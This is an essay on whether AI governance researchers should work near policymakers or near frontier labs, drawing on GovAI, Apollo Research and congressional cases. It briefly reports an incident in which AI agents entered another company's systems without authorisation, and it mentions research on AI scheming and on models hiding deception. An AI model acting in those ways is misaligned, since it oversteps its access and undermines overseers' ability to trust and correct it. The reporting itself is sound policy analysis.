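# Where AI governance research needs to be: near policymakers or near AI labs

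## What AI governance research does and whom it serves

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about artificial intelligence, and how they should. It draws on law, political science, economics and computer science, and its researchers work in think tanks, universities, advocacy groups, government agencies and AI companies. In the neighbouring field of AI safety, where researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, many argue that the work should be done close to the frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governance researchers have more often gathered near the legislators, regulators and officials in Washington, Brussels and London. Whether that makes sense depends on what the research is for and who is supposed to use it.

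A common starting point is the definition by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford and later joined Google DeepMind. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) ties the field to how people make decisions about AI, and to the institutions and arrangements that would help them decide well. The definition has a descriptive half and a normative half, which Dafoe had already separated in lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019). In the descriptive sense, governance is whatever processes produce and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. A researcher who traces how a lab came to release a model is studying governance in this sense. In the normative sense, governance is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones, so work on this half includes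 drafting a better rule for releases.

Neither half of the definition is specific to governments. Dafoe's list of people whose decisions might matter includes AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. Under this definition, a company's board is as proper a subject of research as a parliament, though people in the field disagree about how far governments should come first in practice.

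Dafoe also offers a simple model of how research becomes useful. Research produces assets that somebody later draws on to make an important decision. These assets include written answers to questions, competent advisers, a shared sense of the risks, and the experts' credibility and connections. He guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies in assets other than the written product. This is one insider's estimate from 2020, made without data, and he adds that written answers become more valuable as particular problems grow urgent, so the share may well be lower now. If most of the value does lie in people, in whom they know and who trusts them, then where they live matters a good deal more than it would if the value lay mostly in reports, which can reach a minister from anywhere.

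Whom the research should serve depends partly on where one expects the danger to come from. If the main risk is a single system far more capable than humans, emerging soon and improving itself quickly, Dafoe thinks the priority is to improve the culture and safety expertise of the groups most likely to build it. If AI is more like electricity or the steam engine, a general technology whose harms spread through labour markets, surveillance and military competition, existing political institutions will do more to shape the outcome. Dafoe gives weight to both possibilities and wants the field to be a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking.

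### Five kinds of work

When deciding where to work, the most useful way to divide AI governance research is by what it produces and who uses it.

| Kind of work | Typical output | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Public-policy research | Reports and proposals on what governments should do | Legislators, regulators, ministries |
| Direct advice and briefing | Testimony, meetings, answers to officials' questions | Particular policymakers and their staff |
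| Advocacy | Bill text, coalitions, campaigns, public scorecards | Legislators and the public, sometimes labs |
| Research on how labs govern themselves | Studies of companies' internal rules and controls | Labs, and officials who might regulate them |
| Technical governance | Evaluation methods, compute measurement, verification tools | Governments, auditors and labs |

Most outsiders picture AI governance research as public-policy research. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to enter the field, gives the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, as the leading example in its guide *AI policy and strategy research*. CSET's researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers gave AI much thought. When the government later needed expertise, they had reports ready. They testified to Congress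 on how useful such controls might be, and CSET's founding director later advised the president on technology and national security.

A briefing is narrower than a report, because it has a known audience and usually a date. On 30 September 2026 Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), covered a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without authorisation. It also covered similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate the next case. Other briefings are private. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to speak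 to senators from both parties for an hour in September.

Advocates want a particular decision from a particular person. Advocacy is not strictly research, but the line between think tanks and advocacy groups is blurry, and some organisations do both. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* traces the history of one result, SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, introduced in February 2024, would have required safety testing before release and assigned liability for certain harms. The governor vetoed it seven months later and set up a panel, which suggested transparency rules instead. Wiener's office and the advocacy groups that co-sponsored the new bill built on that suggestion. To keep the bill moving, they limited it to the largest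 companies and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. The governor signed it in September 2025. Advocates also try to influence labs directly. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on criteria such as their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Research on how labs govern themselves deals with decisions that may never come before a legislature. A primer in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* covers AI systems that a company uses internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a lab may start using such a system before fully assessing it, so staff discover what it can do as they work with it. The system may have wide permissions to change code and run commands. Some companies give access to all staff and others only to a few teams or executives, and other AI systems may use it too. The people in the lab who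 grant the permissions are best placed to act on this analysis, and they hold most of the facts that a researcher would need to write it.

Technical governance is the newest label of the five. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this work from AI safety research, which aims directly at making systems safer. According to the paper, technical governance can show where intervention is needed, as when progress in video generation signals a coming problem with deepfakes. It can also show decision-makers which of several options would work and provide the means of enforcement, such as a reliable way to audit a model from the outside. The paper sorts the open problems by capacity (such as assessment, access, verification and security) and by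 target (data, compute, models, deployment). It comes with a two-page brief for policymakers, which is probably the part most officials would read.

Nvidia's response to US export controls shows what happens when this kind of work is missing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain level of performance in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia released a new chip for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials had agreed on the goal, but the rule failed because of the numerical threshold it used.

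### Two arguments about place

Proponents of doing AI safety work near frontier labs argue that it gives researchers better access to talent, informal information, models and decision-makers. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, expanded to California, AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* cited the chance to hire more top people and to engage more with the wider research community. People near the labs also hear information in conversation long before anyone publishes it. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that outside evaluators need to work inside the lab with the same access as employees, because tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also make their decisions internally, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that being inside a lab gives him a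 better understanding of the choices its leaders face and more chances to advise them. The essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* makes the more general argument that the further a researcher is from the system a lab eventually deploys, the less influence that researcher may have over it.

People who favour working near policymakers use the same reasoning, but they say the user of most governance research is an official, and officials work in capitals. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, specific people in specific places make AI policy, so the choice of workplace matters enormously. The companion guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, explains that politicians have no time to become expert in every subject they deal with, so they rely on people they trust and often settle things in informal conversation, which puts distant researchers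 at a disadvantage. A good idea has no effect until someone in government writes it into a bill or a rule. One unnamed expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." All of this is advice from one careers organisation about one country, and it is mostly based on how insiders believe Washington works, not on measurement.

### Access and influence

People argue for placing researchers near policymakers or near AI labs partly because either location would give them access to decision-makers, through meetings, briefings, testimony or requests for advice. Access does not always lead to influence, which is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the research or advice. Researchers can count meetings, but to show influence they have to know what the decision-maker would have done otherwise, and usually nobody does.

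The September hearing clearly gave its witnesses access to policymakers. Apollo's chief executive also testified, and *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed four steps for the government to take before models learn to hide deception. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, seemed receptive to making developers pay for damage their systems cause. But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), published the next day, reported that senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Nobody could yet point to a decision that the witnesses had changed, but this doesn't count against them, because a single hearing rarely produces one. According to Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, but his absence doesn't show that OpenAI has less influence in Washington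 than METR does.

Even when advocates clearly succeed, it is uncertain how much credit they deserve. Advocates co-sponsored SB 53, but the governor's panel supplied the bill's template, and industry fought over its definitions until the final hours. 80,000 Hours calls the advocates' role crucial but acknowledges that several groups may claim partial credit for the same result. The effect of research is even harder to trace. After a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given study made the difference or whether the policy was good. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, thought that most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged on getting policy implemented.

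Dafoe draws on the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, and concludes that experts need "trusted access" to the people with power. Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer had that access, and without them the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed. But General Leslie Groves nearly stopped the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it to the world, distorted it and argued for it badly. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and by Dafoe's account his sketch, which required no such access, helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger before the weapons existed. Access therefore seems helpful and sometimes necessary, but it doesn't guarantee influence and isn't the only way to have it.

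The disagreement over where governance researchers should live comes down to three questions:

- Does nearness produce access? It may be that access follows reputation, and that a committee will invite a known expert from anywhere. Hobbhahn's organisation had opened an office in San Francisco by May 2026, and he was testifying in Washington by September.
- Are the two kinds of place really separate? AISI is a government body with an office among the labs, and California's legislators write rules for companies in their own state.
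- How much of the field does the policy case cover? It fits public-policy research and briefing closely, and most advocacy. It fits studies of labs' internal controls much less well, and technical governance has users on both sides. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, a job advertisement, describes the group's mission as helping decision-makers "in government and industry".

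## Where AI governance organisations have put their offices

GovAI spent its first nine years in university towns and now has offices in two capitals. Apollo Research started in London, and in May 2026 it announced an office in San Francisco and plans for another in Washington. Researchers across the field are less concentrated around parliaments than people usually assume. Organisations often move only the staff who talk to officials.

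### GovAI's move to the capitals

GovAI began in 2016 at Yale, where Dafoe taught. He then moved to Oxford, and from 2018 the group was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, so GovAI separated from the university and relaunched that October as an independent nonprofit. Its staff kept working in the same Oxford building as the institute. GovAI did not launch its London office until June 2025.

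That long wait makes it harder to explain the London move as only an attempt to be near ministers. GovAI stayed in Oxford, among academics it already knew, for almost four years when no university tied it to the city. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, which may have removed one reason for staying. When GovAI announced the move, it mentioned new possibilities for collaboration in the UK, and the guests at the launch came from academia and industry as well as government. Google DeepMind is also based in London, and it employs Dafoe and three other affiliates listed on GovAI's *Team* page. Another affiliate, Jade Leung, is the chief technology officer of AISI. A researcher in GovAI's London office can therefore reach a frontier lab about as easily as a government department, so the move is consistent with both the argument for being near policymakers and the argument for being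 near labs.

GovAI was writing for American officials well before it had permanent staff in Washington. GovAI (2026) points to comments it sent to federal agencies as early as 2022, and to some of the first work on compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. It launched a Washington office in 2025 and, in GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, offered visiting researchers a desk and an $18,000 stipend for three months. The premises seem to have been provisional, because in the summer of 2026 GovAI was recruiting a Washington chief of staff whose duties included searching for an office. It announced a permanent one on 13 November 2026.

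GovAI's research team in Washington is still small. GovAI counted six US policy researchers in mid-2026 and five in November, and both times it hoped to reach dozens. GovAI's full staff list has about 60 people. Visiting fellows outnumber the permanent researchers. Thirteen came in the autumn of 2025 and 17 in the summer of 2026, each for a full-time, three-month programme. GovAI also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three cohorts have finished it and a fourth will finish in December.

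It has also lacked a leader. In its *Head of US Policy* advertisement, which had an August 2026 deadline, GovAI described the lack of a focused lead as its largest constraint on growth in the city. The staff list in November included a Head of DC Fellowship but no Head of US Policy, though someone may have accepted the job and not yet started. Until that person arrives, the "dozens" are an ambition rather than a description of GovAI's current presence there.

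When GovAI decided to expand in the United States, it chose Washington. It has some remote staff in San Francisco but no office there. Washington suits the work its researchers have published in the past year, on American jobs, the cost of building data centres, the US military's difficulties in adopting AI, and the risk of AI-enabled attacks on the power grid. Federal departments are the natural readers for most of this. A lab might want some of it too, but it could hardly act on a study of military procurement.

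### Apollo Research's split

Apollo Research had a harder choice because it does both technical research and governance work. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced both its San Francisco office and its Washington plan. Three people were already working in San Francisco, and Apollo wanted ten or more there by the end of the year.

The San Francisco jobs were largely technical. Apollo was hiring for two teams whose recruits could work in either London or San Francisco. One researches scheming (when AI models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend), and the other builds monitoring software for coding agents. Apollo did not say why it chose San Francisco, perhaps because it thought the reason was obvious. Its evaluators test models for the labs before release, and several of those labs are in or near the city.

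Apollo said it would open an office in Washington in June 2026 because US government interest in its work had increased significantly. Staff would keep officials informed about scheming, loss of control and the AI systems that companies use internally, and would help develop policy on what these mean for government procurement and national security. In late 2025, Apollo had already advertised for a specialist in Washington to lead its dealings with the US intelligence community and expand its existing relationships, in a notice headed *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*.

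It is unclear whether the Washington office opened. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page, which links to posts from November 2026, lists San Francisco as the year's new office and does not mention Washington. Apollo does not appear to have announced an opening or named anyone who works there. One or two people may well be working there, as companies do not always publicise a small office, particularly one that deals with intelligence agencies. The plan is good evidence of what Apollo wanted in May, but weak evidence of where its staff are now.

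Apollo Research's job advertisement, *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)*, requires recruits to work in person in London or San Francisco. It does not offer Washington as an option, even though the team regularly briefs congressional committees, the offices of individual members and the intelligence community. Apollo wants these researchers to work closely with the colleagues who run its experiments and turn the results into claims that policymakers can use. They study how labs control their internal systems and what happens when a lab hands its research over to AI. For that work, being near people who have tested the models is probably more useful than being near officials.

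Apollo put, or tried to put, the person who handles its government relations in Washington, and kept the people who write its analysis beside its technical staff. GovAI, by contrast, is hiring researchers to live in Washington. This must be partly because GovAI's economists and security analysts have no lab on site to stay close to.

Apollo presented its work before the US Senate in 2023, the year it was founded, and dealt with Congress and the EU AI Office in 2024, all before it announced an American office. By its own account, the government's interest came before the plan for an office. Someone who looked only at a later map of offices might wrongly conclude that Apollo had officials' attention because it had moved to Washington.

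### Headquarters in one city, policy staff in another

Several other organisations divide their staff in much the same way as Apollo. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Washington. In the autumn of 2025 it sought one or two policy advisers there. According to its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* advertisement, its staff who focus on the US government live in the Washington area, and the new advisers would have to live there too. They would not need to come to the office every day, and Open Philanthropy offered to pay for a remote workspace. The advisers would build coalitions and relationships and, if they made grants, might direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year. Open Philanthropy told applicants that this was not a research position.

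ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, started in London in 2023 and later began setting up an office in Washington. By then, more than 25 British lawmakers had backed its warnings. Its *(US) Policy Advisor* advertisement was for two people to work on site, briefing policymakers and building coalitions. One example of a target they might work to was 30 engaged members of Congress by June. A campaigner with that target needs to be able to walk to members' offices, so it is hard to imagine an advocacy group choosing to base them elsewhere.

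CivAI, a nonprofit that shows officials and civil society groups what AI can do through live software demonstrations, has an office in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Its job posting *Director of Policy (Washington, DC or Berkeley, CA)* let the successful candidate live in either place. CivAI wanted a significant presence in Washington in any case, and a director based in the Bay Area should expect to travel there often, though some demonstrations might be virtual. CivAI had by then delivered more than 200 briefings to government and civil society organisations, so its Californian base had evidently not prevented it from finding an audience. The travel requirement suggests that it still saw distance from Washington as a disadvantage and was willing to pay for flights to reduce it.

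Technical groups also hire near policymakers when they take up policy. Palisade Research, which studies the security risks of AI systems, based its *Congressional Policy Lead* job in Washington. The job consists of following the congressional calendar, briefing offices and drafting proposals that their staff can turn into bills.

In Europe the equivalent city is Brussels. In late summer 2026, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, was advertising remote jobs on its European team on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, with a preference for people in Brussels. That is a weaker demand than Open Philanthropy's, and it may only mean that The Future Society expected its best candidates to be spread across several countries.

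A snapshot of the same board showed nine policy openings at think tanks, nonprofits and one lab, Anthropic. Six could be based in Washington, though three of those also allowed another city. The other three were in London, in Menlo Park near San Francisco, and at The Future Society. Nine listings from one community's job board are far too few to establish what share of jobs is in each place, but they fit the cases above, in which the advertised jobs mostly involve contact with officials. Job advertisements therefore probably overstate how much organisations favour capitals, since one that already has its researchers in Oxford or Berkeley does not need to advertise for them in Washington.

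The clearest exception is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), from its chief executive to a US Senate forum, described MIRI as a research nonprofit based in Berkeley that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. MIRI has since shifted from technical research towards policy and advocacy, and now has a technical governance team that works on questions such as how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Although the main users of that work would be governments, MIRI stayed in Berkeley rather than moving to Washington when it changed direction. It was already established in Berkeley, where people who understand AI hardware and models are easy to find.

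### How large the field is, and why it is hard to map

Individual cases don't show how typical they are. The nearest thing to a census is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), a post that lists AI safety organisations and estimates how many people work at each. It divides them into technical and non-technical organisations, and the non-technical category includes policy, governance, advocacy and some forecasting. The figures are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one.

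| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2022 | About 300 | About 100 |
| Staff in 2025 | About 600 | About 500 |
| Organisations, as stated in the text | 70, of which 67 active | 49 |
| Organisations in the published table | 70 | 45 |
| Annual growth in staff | 21% | About 30% |

On these numbers, the share of people in AI safety who do technical work fell from three in four in 2022 to a little over half in 2025. People who say that AI safety work belongs near the labs may have the 2022 field in mind.

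The largest employer in each list is a government body. AISI has 50 technical staff, more than Anthropic's 40, and the European AI Office has 50 non-technical staff. Governments choose where to put their agencies, so these numbers are weak evidence of where independent researchers prefer to work. The same is true of the numbers for lab staff. Without AISI, the AI Office, their American counterpart, the governance teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, which is a funder, the table has 39 organisations with about 369 staff. The largest is GovAI, with 40.

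McAleese's list does not give locations for the 39 organisations. Even if it did, its headcounts would be too rough to show what share of governance researchers work in Washington, London or San Francisco. McAleese found the organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. For the non-technical groups, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

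People who knew the organisations quickly found errors. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group at Berkeley, replied that it had about 18 full-time equivalents, not the 10 McAleese had listed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the figure for his centre was too high. McAleese had listed 25 people there, but the centre's subjects range from ethics to the humanities, and the researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the staff did work relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Accepting his correction would remove about 19 people from Cambridge, nearly as many as the 20 listed for CSET, the best-known Washington think tank on the list. A single comment could therefore change a city's share about as much as adding or removing a major institution.

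The table's gaps are worst for Washington. It includes CSET but omits RAND, which has a large office just outside the city, and the Center for a New American Security, though both study AI policy. Most researchers at such places would not describe themselves as working on AI safety. Critics of the post made the general point that it counts people at organisations that use that label and misses those who do similar work without it. Several Chinese groups were also missing. A count by city from this list would tend to understate Washington, but measuring by how much would require a proper survey of its think tanks.

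Organisations with more than one office are hard to assign to a single place. Assigning each group to its main office would count all 40 of GovAI's people as being in London, including those in Washington and San Francisco, and could not sensibly place a remote organisation. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, appears on both lists, with 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI and MIRI also appear on both.

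The technical list is also geographically spread out, with research groups at Cambridge, MIT, New York University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Peking University. The academics who run these groups presumably live where their university jobs are. It oversimplifies both fields to say, as people sometimes do, that technical researchers are near the labs and governance researchers are near parliaments.

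### What else decides an address

Organisations often end up in a city for practical reasons, such as where a key researcher works, so an office in Washington doesn't necessarily reflect a belief that nearness to policymakers matters. GovAI's early locations mostly followed Dafoe's academic career. It was in New Haven while he worked at Yale and in Oxford once he worked there, and neither city has a national government or a frontier lab.

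Immigration rules also matter, and they tend to favour London over Washington. GovAI's Washington fellowship in early 2027 accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. Its London fellowship runs over the same months and offers fellows temporary work visas, according to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026). A Brazilian or Indian researcher who wanted to study American policy would usually have to do so from London. ControlAI likewise helps exceptional recruits with British visas but not American ones, and CivAI does not sponsor a visa for its policy director job. Larger employers can be more generous. GovAI sponsors visas for permanent jobs in Washington, and Open Philanthropy offered to do so for eligible advisers. The effect is probably strongest on junior researchers, who depend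 on fellowships to enter the field and then build their careers where they first found colleagues.

Funding also affects where people work. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington's congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The funder may have believed strongly in the value of being near policymakers, and its willingness to pay for these posts is some evidence of that value. But if many organisations open offices in the same city with the same funder's help, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them may have gone there for the grants.

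An organisation's choice of city is most informative in a country where it has no existing base. GovAI, ControlAI and Apollo were all working from London when they chose a city for their first American office, so none was tied to a location by an existing lease or a founder's university post in the United States. GovAI and ControlAI, which write for policymakers or lobby them, went to Washington. Apollo, which does technical research on AI models alongside its governance work, opened in San Francisco and planned to add an office in Washington. These choices match whom each organisation needs to meet, a pattern that habit or convenience would not have predicted. However, the sample is small, and visas and funding may have influenced all three.

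## The case for working near policymakers

GovAI tells applicants for its Washington chief of staff job that they will "operate where AI policy is being decided". That summarizes the case for working near policymakers, but it doesn't explain what a researcher can do in Washington that they couldn't do by email from Oxford. People who make the case usually have in mind several kinds of exchange between researchers and officials. Some of these depend on proximity much more than others, since an official can phone an expert anywhere in the world but can't take a classified document out of a secure room. Most of the evidence is again from American job advertisements and career advice.

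### Hearing the question early

Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. He says congressional staff tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI" and that they have no other direction. At that point there is no bill or hearing, and the member of Congress may not have chosen a topic. A researcher who hears about it then can suggest one, rather than only commenting later on somebody else's choice. According to 80,000 Hours, people in Washington describe an issue at this stage as "in the water", meaning that many people are discussing it but it has not reached the formal agenda.

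Official notice comes much later. U.S. House committees normally have to announce a hearing a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). For a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, they need to give only about three days' notice and publish the text 24 hours before. A researcher who relied on these announcements would have a week to prepare evidence for a hearing, and the committee might well have chosen its witnesses already.

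A think tank can learn early what policymakers' staff are asking without moving everyone to Washington. One well-connected colleague there can tell the others, which is roughly how Apollo Research planned to divide its work. But a question loses detail as people pass it on. The colleague who heard it could have asked what the official meant, what the office had already ruled out and when it needed an answer.

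### Quick answers and private analysis

Officials often need help sooner than anyone could write a report. A former insider told Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, that the White House chief of staff looks only about ten days ahead. Congress usually moves more slowly, but its staff cover many subjects at once and, according to 80,000 Hours, commonly work more than 60 hours a week while Congress is in session. They may want a single number from a researcher, or a warning that a definition would cover the wrong companies.

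Distance matters less than one might expect, since an official can call a researcher in Berkeley as quickly as one across the street. London is less convenient because early evening in Washington is close to midnight there. It is harder to be the person the official thinks of calling, but preparation helps wherever the researcher lives. During COVID-19, as 80,000 Hours points out, policymakers turned almost overnight to specialists who had spent years on biosecurity. CSET's early work on export controls proved useful in the same way.

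Other requests lead to work that the public never sees. GovAI wants its Head of US Policy to guide "non-public analysis that we produce in response to stakeholder demand" as well as published reports. The chief of staff would deal with requests that reach GovAI's leaders in Washington and handle sensitive information discreetly. GovAI does not give examples of these requests, but a Senate aide comparing three versions of a rule, for example, might not want companies or the other party to know which ones the senator is considering. To get useful advice, the aide also has to explain the politics, such as which committee chair would object. Many people would rather discuss that in person than by email.

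Congress could get much of this analysis from its own staff, as it once did. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports for committees. Its work ranged from quick reactions to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer reports that a team of more than 100 people at Congress's Government Accountability Office now does similar work. Kevin Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls it "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent office and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. If Congress rebuilt such an office, legislators would have less need for outside researchers nearby, but Kosar sees little sign that it wants to.

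### Trust, and getting staff into one room

GovAI wants its Washington staff to be "honest brokers with a service orientation", meaning they should respond to what officials need, work with people of differing politics, and help officials decide well without pushing a predetermined conclusion. Officials usually cannot check a technical claim, so they have to judge the person making it. Repeated meetings make that easier, because after a few months an official knows whether a researcher's earlier advice held up and whether the researcher admits to being unsure.

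The best argument for being there in person, I would say, concerns who advises officials when independent researchers stay away.

Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings, which favour the company's interests, stand in for independent advice. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though not all of Meta's and Google's spending concerned AI. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told". A think tank that works only by email is competing for legislators' attention with lobbyists who can visit in person.

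Reputation can replace some of this contact. CivAI is based in Berkeley but regularly meets policymakers and their staff. However, it shows them software they can judge for themselves, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. An analyst needs more trust to get an official to accept an estimate of what a testing programme would cost.

Researchers also bring officials together. Congress has 535 members, and 80,000 Hours notes that people sometimes describe their offices as small businesses, each with its own priorities. A researcher who briefs them separately may leave each with a different idea of the problem. At a dinner or seminar, staff hear the same explanation, learn who else is interested, and can continue the conversation without the researcher. FAI co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that holds dinners and expert sessions. GovAI's part-time course meets weekly for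 12 weeks and deliberately includes both parties.

Organizations that host events for policymakers generally need to be near them, because someone who works 60 hours a week might come to a dinner but would seldom fly to one. But FAI's network also takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so they will sometimes travel for something they cannot get at home. GovAI has not yet decided what events to hold in Washington, and it wants the chief of staff to help decide.

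### Moving into government

80,000 Hours considers distance from decision-makers the biggest drawback of working at a think tank. Since many think tanks are already in Washington, this distance comes more from a researcher's role than from geography. Researchers can close it by joining the government, and think tanks are a common route. New administrations have thousands of political posts to fill and often recruit from think tanks that share their outlook. A junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into government. Many junior congressional staff also start at think tanks.

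People move in the other direction too. Dean Ball left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in August 2025, and a month later the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published his account of the job, *What It's Like to Work at the White House* (2025). Former officials can tell researchers how an office really reaches decisions, and former researchers in government are more likely to return old colleagues' calls. Both depend on people knowing one another, which is easier when they have worked in the same city.

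Fellowships can speed up the move. The Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress. 80,000 Hours recommends both to people who expect the important decisions on AI to come soon, and notes that fellowships can bypass many of the hurdles in the notoriously slow federal hiring process. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. GovAI's Washington fellowship trains researchers without placing them in government.

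Placement fellowships are evidence that working inside government is valuable, but they weaken the case for spending years nearby first, because a fellowship can put an engineer from Texas in a Senate office within months. Some critics object that these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

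### Secure rooms

Distance can be an absolute barrier when the work is classified. A researcher with a security clearance can see the intelligence or test results that explain why officials want a rule, but can discuss them only in an approved room, not on a video call from home. Congress also sometimes closes hearings on national security grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Armed Services Committee lets members send personal staff with top secret clearances to these closed hearings if the chair approves.

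But few governance researchers can benefit from this. A clearance can take more than a year, and only US citizens can get one, which excludes many of the people GovAI employs or trains in London. An agency or contractor must also sponsor the application, so renting a desk in Washington does not help. Secure rooms also exist at military bases and national laboratories elsewhere in the country. Researchers without clearances can still write an analysis from public information for officials to compare with what they know.

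### A clause on model testing, from draft to vote

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would establish in law, for five years, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models. The successive versions of the clause on CAISI's testing agreements with companies show how much time a researcher would have had to help.

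The same committee had already approved a bill for a similar centre in September 2024, in the session covered by *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later announced at a hearing that he was working on a bill to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk reported this before any text was public, so a researcher anywhere could have known that the bill was coming.

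On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of nearly 270 pages, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), invited comments from experts and the public. The draft gave CAISI a general duty to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign competitors.

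Two weeks later, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a separate bill on CAISI. A version dated 16 June, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contained a more specific testing clause. CAISI would set up voluntary agreements under which it could assess the risks of advanced systems to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The clause was muddled, and read literally, it would have companies agree to develop or evaluate AI systems in order to conduct evaluations.

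By Monday 22 June, Obernolte had a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It clarified that the agreements were for testing and excluded companies located in countries that US law treats as foreign adversaries. It also replaced the term "frontier system" throughout with a category based on whether a system's capabilities have security implications. CAISI would define that category with intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The committee summarised all this as "conforming and technical changes", so anyone who read only the summary would have missed that the clause now covered different companies and systems.

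Three Democrats then proposed additions. Bill Foster's, dated Tuesday afternoon and published as the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), added AI agents, which act on their own towards a user's goal, to the systems for which CAISI would help develop testing standards. Valerie Foushee's followed on Wednesday evening, in another House Science Committee text, and concerned using such testing to advance interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. An hour later, according to the committee's copy, George Whitesides proposed adding AI systems' ability to do AI research autonomously to the list of risks in the testing clause. The committee accepted all three on Thursday and approved the bill 29 to 0.

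| Date in 2026 | Event | What a researcher could offer | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
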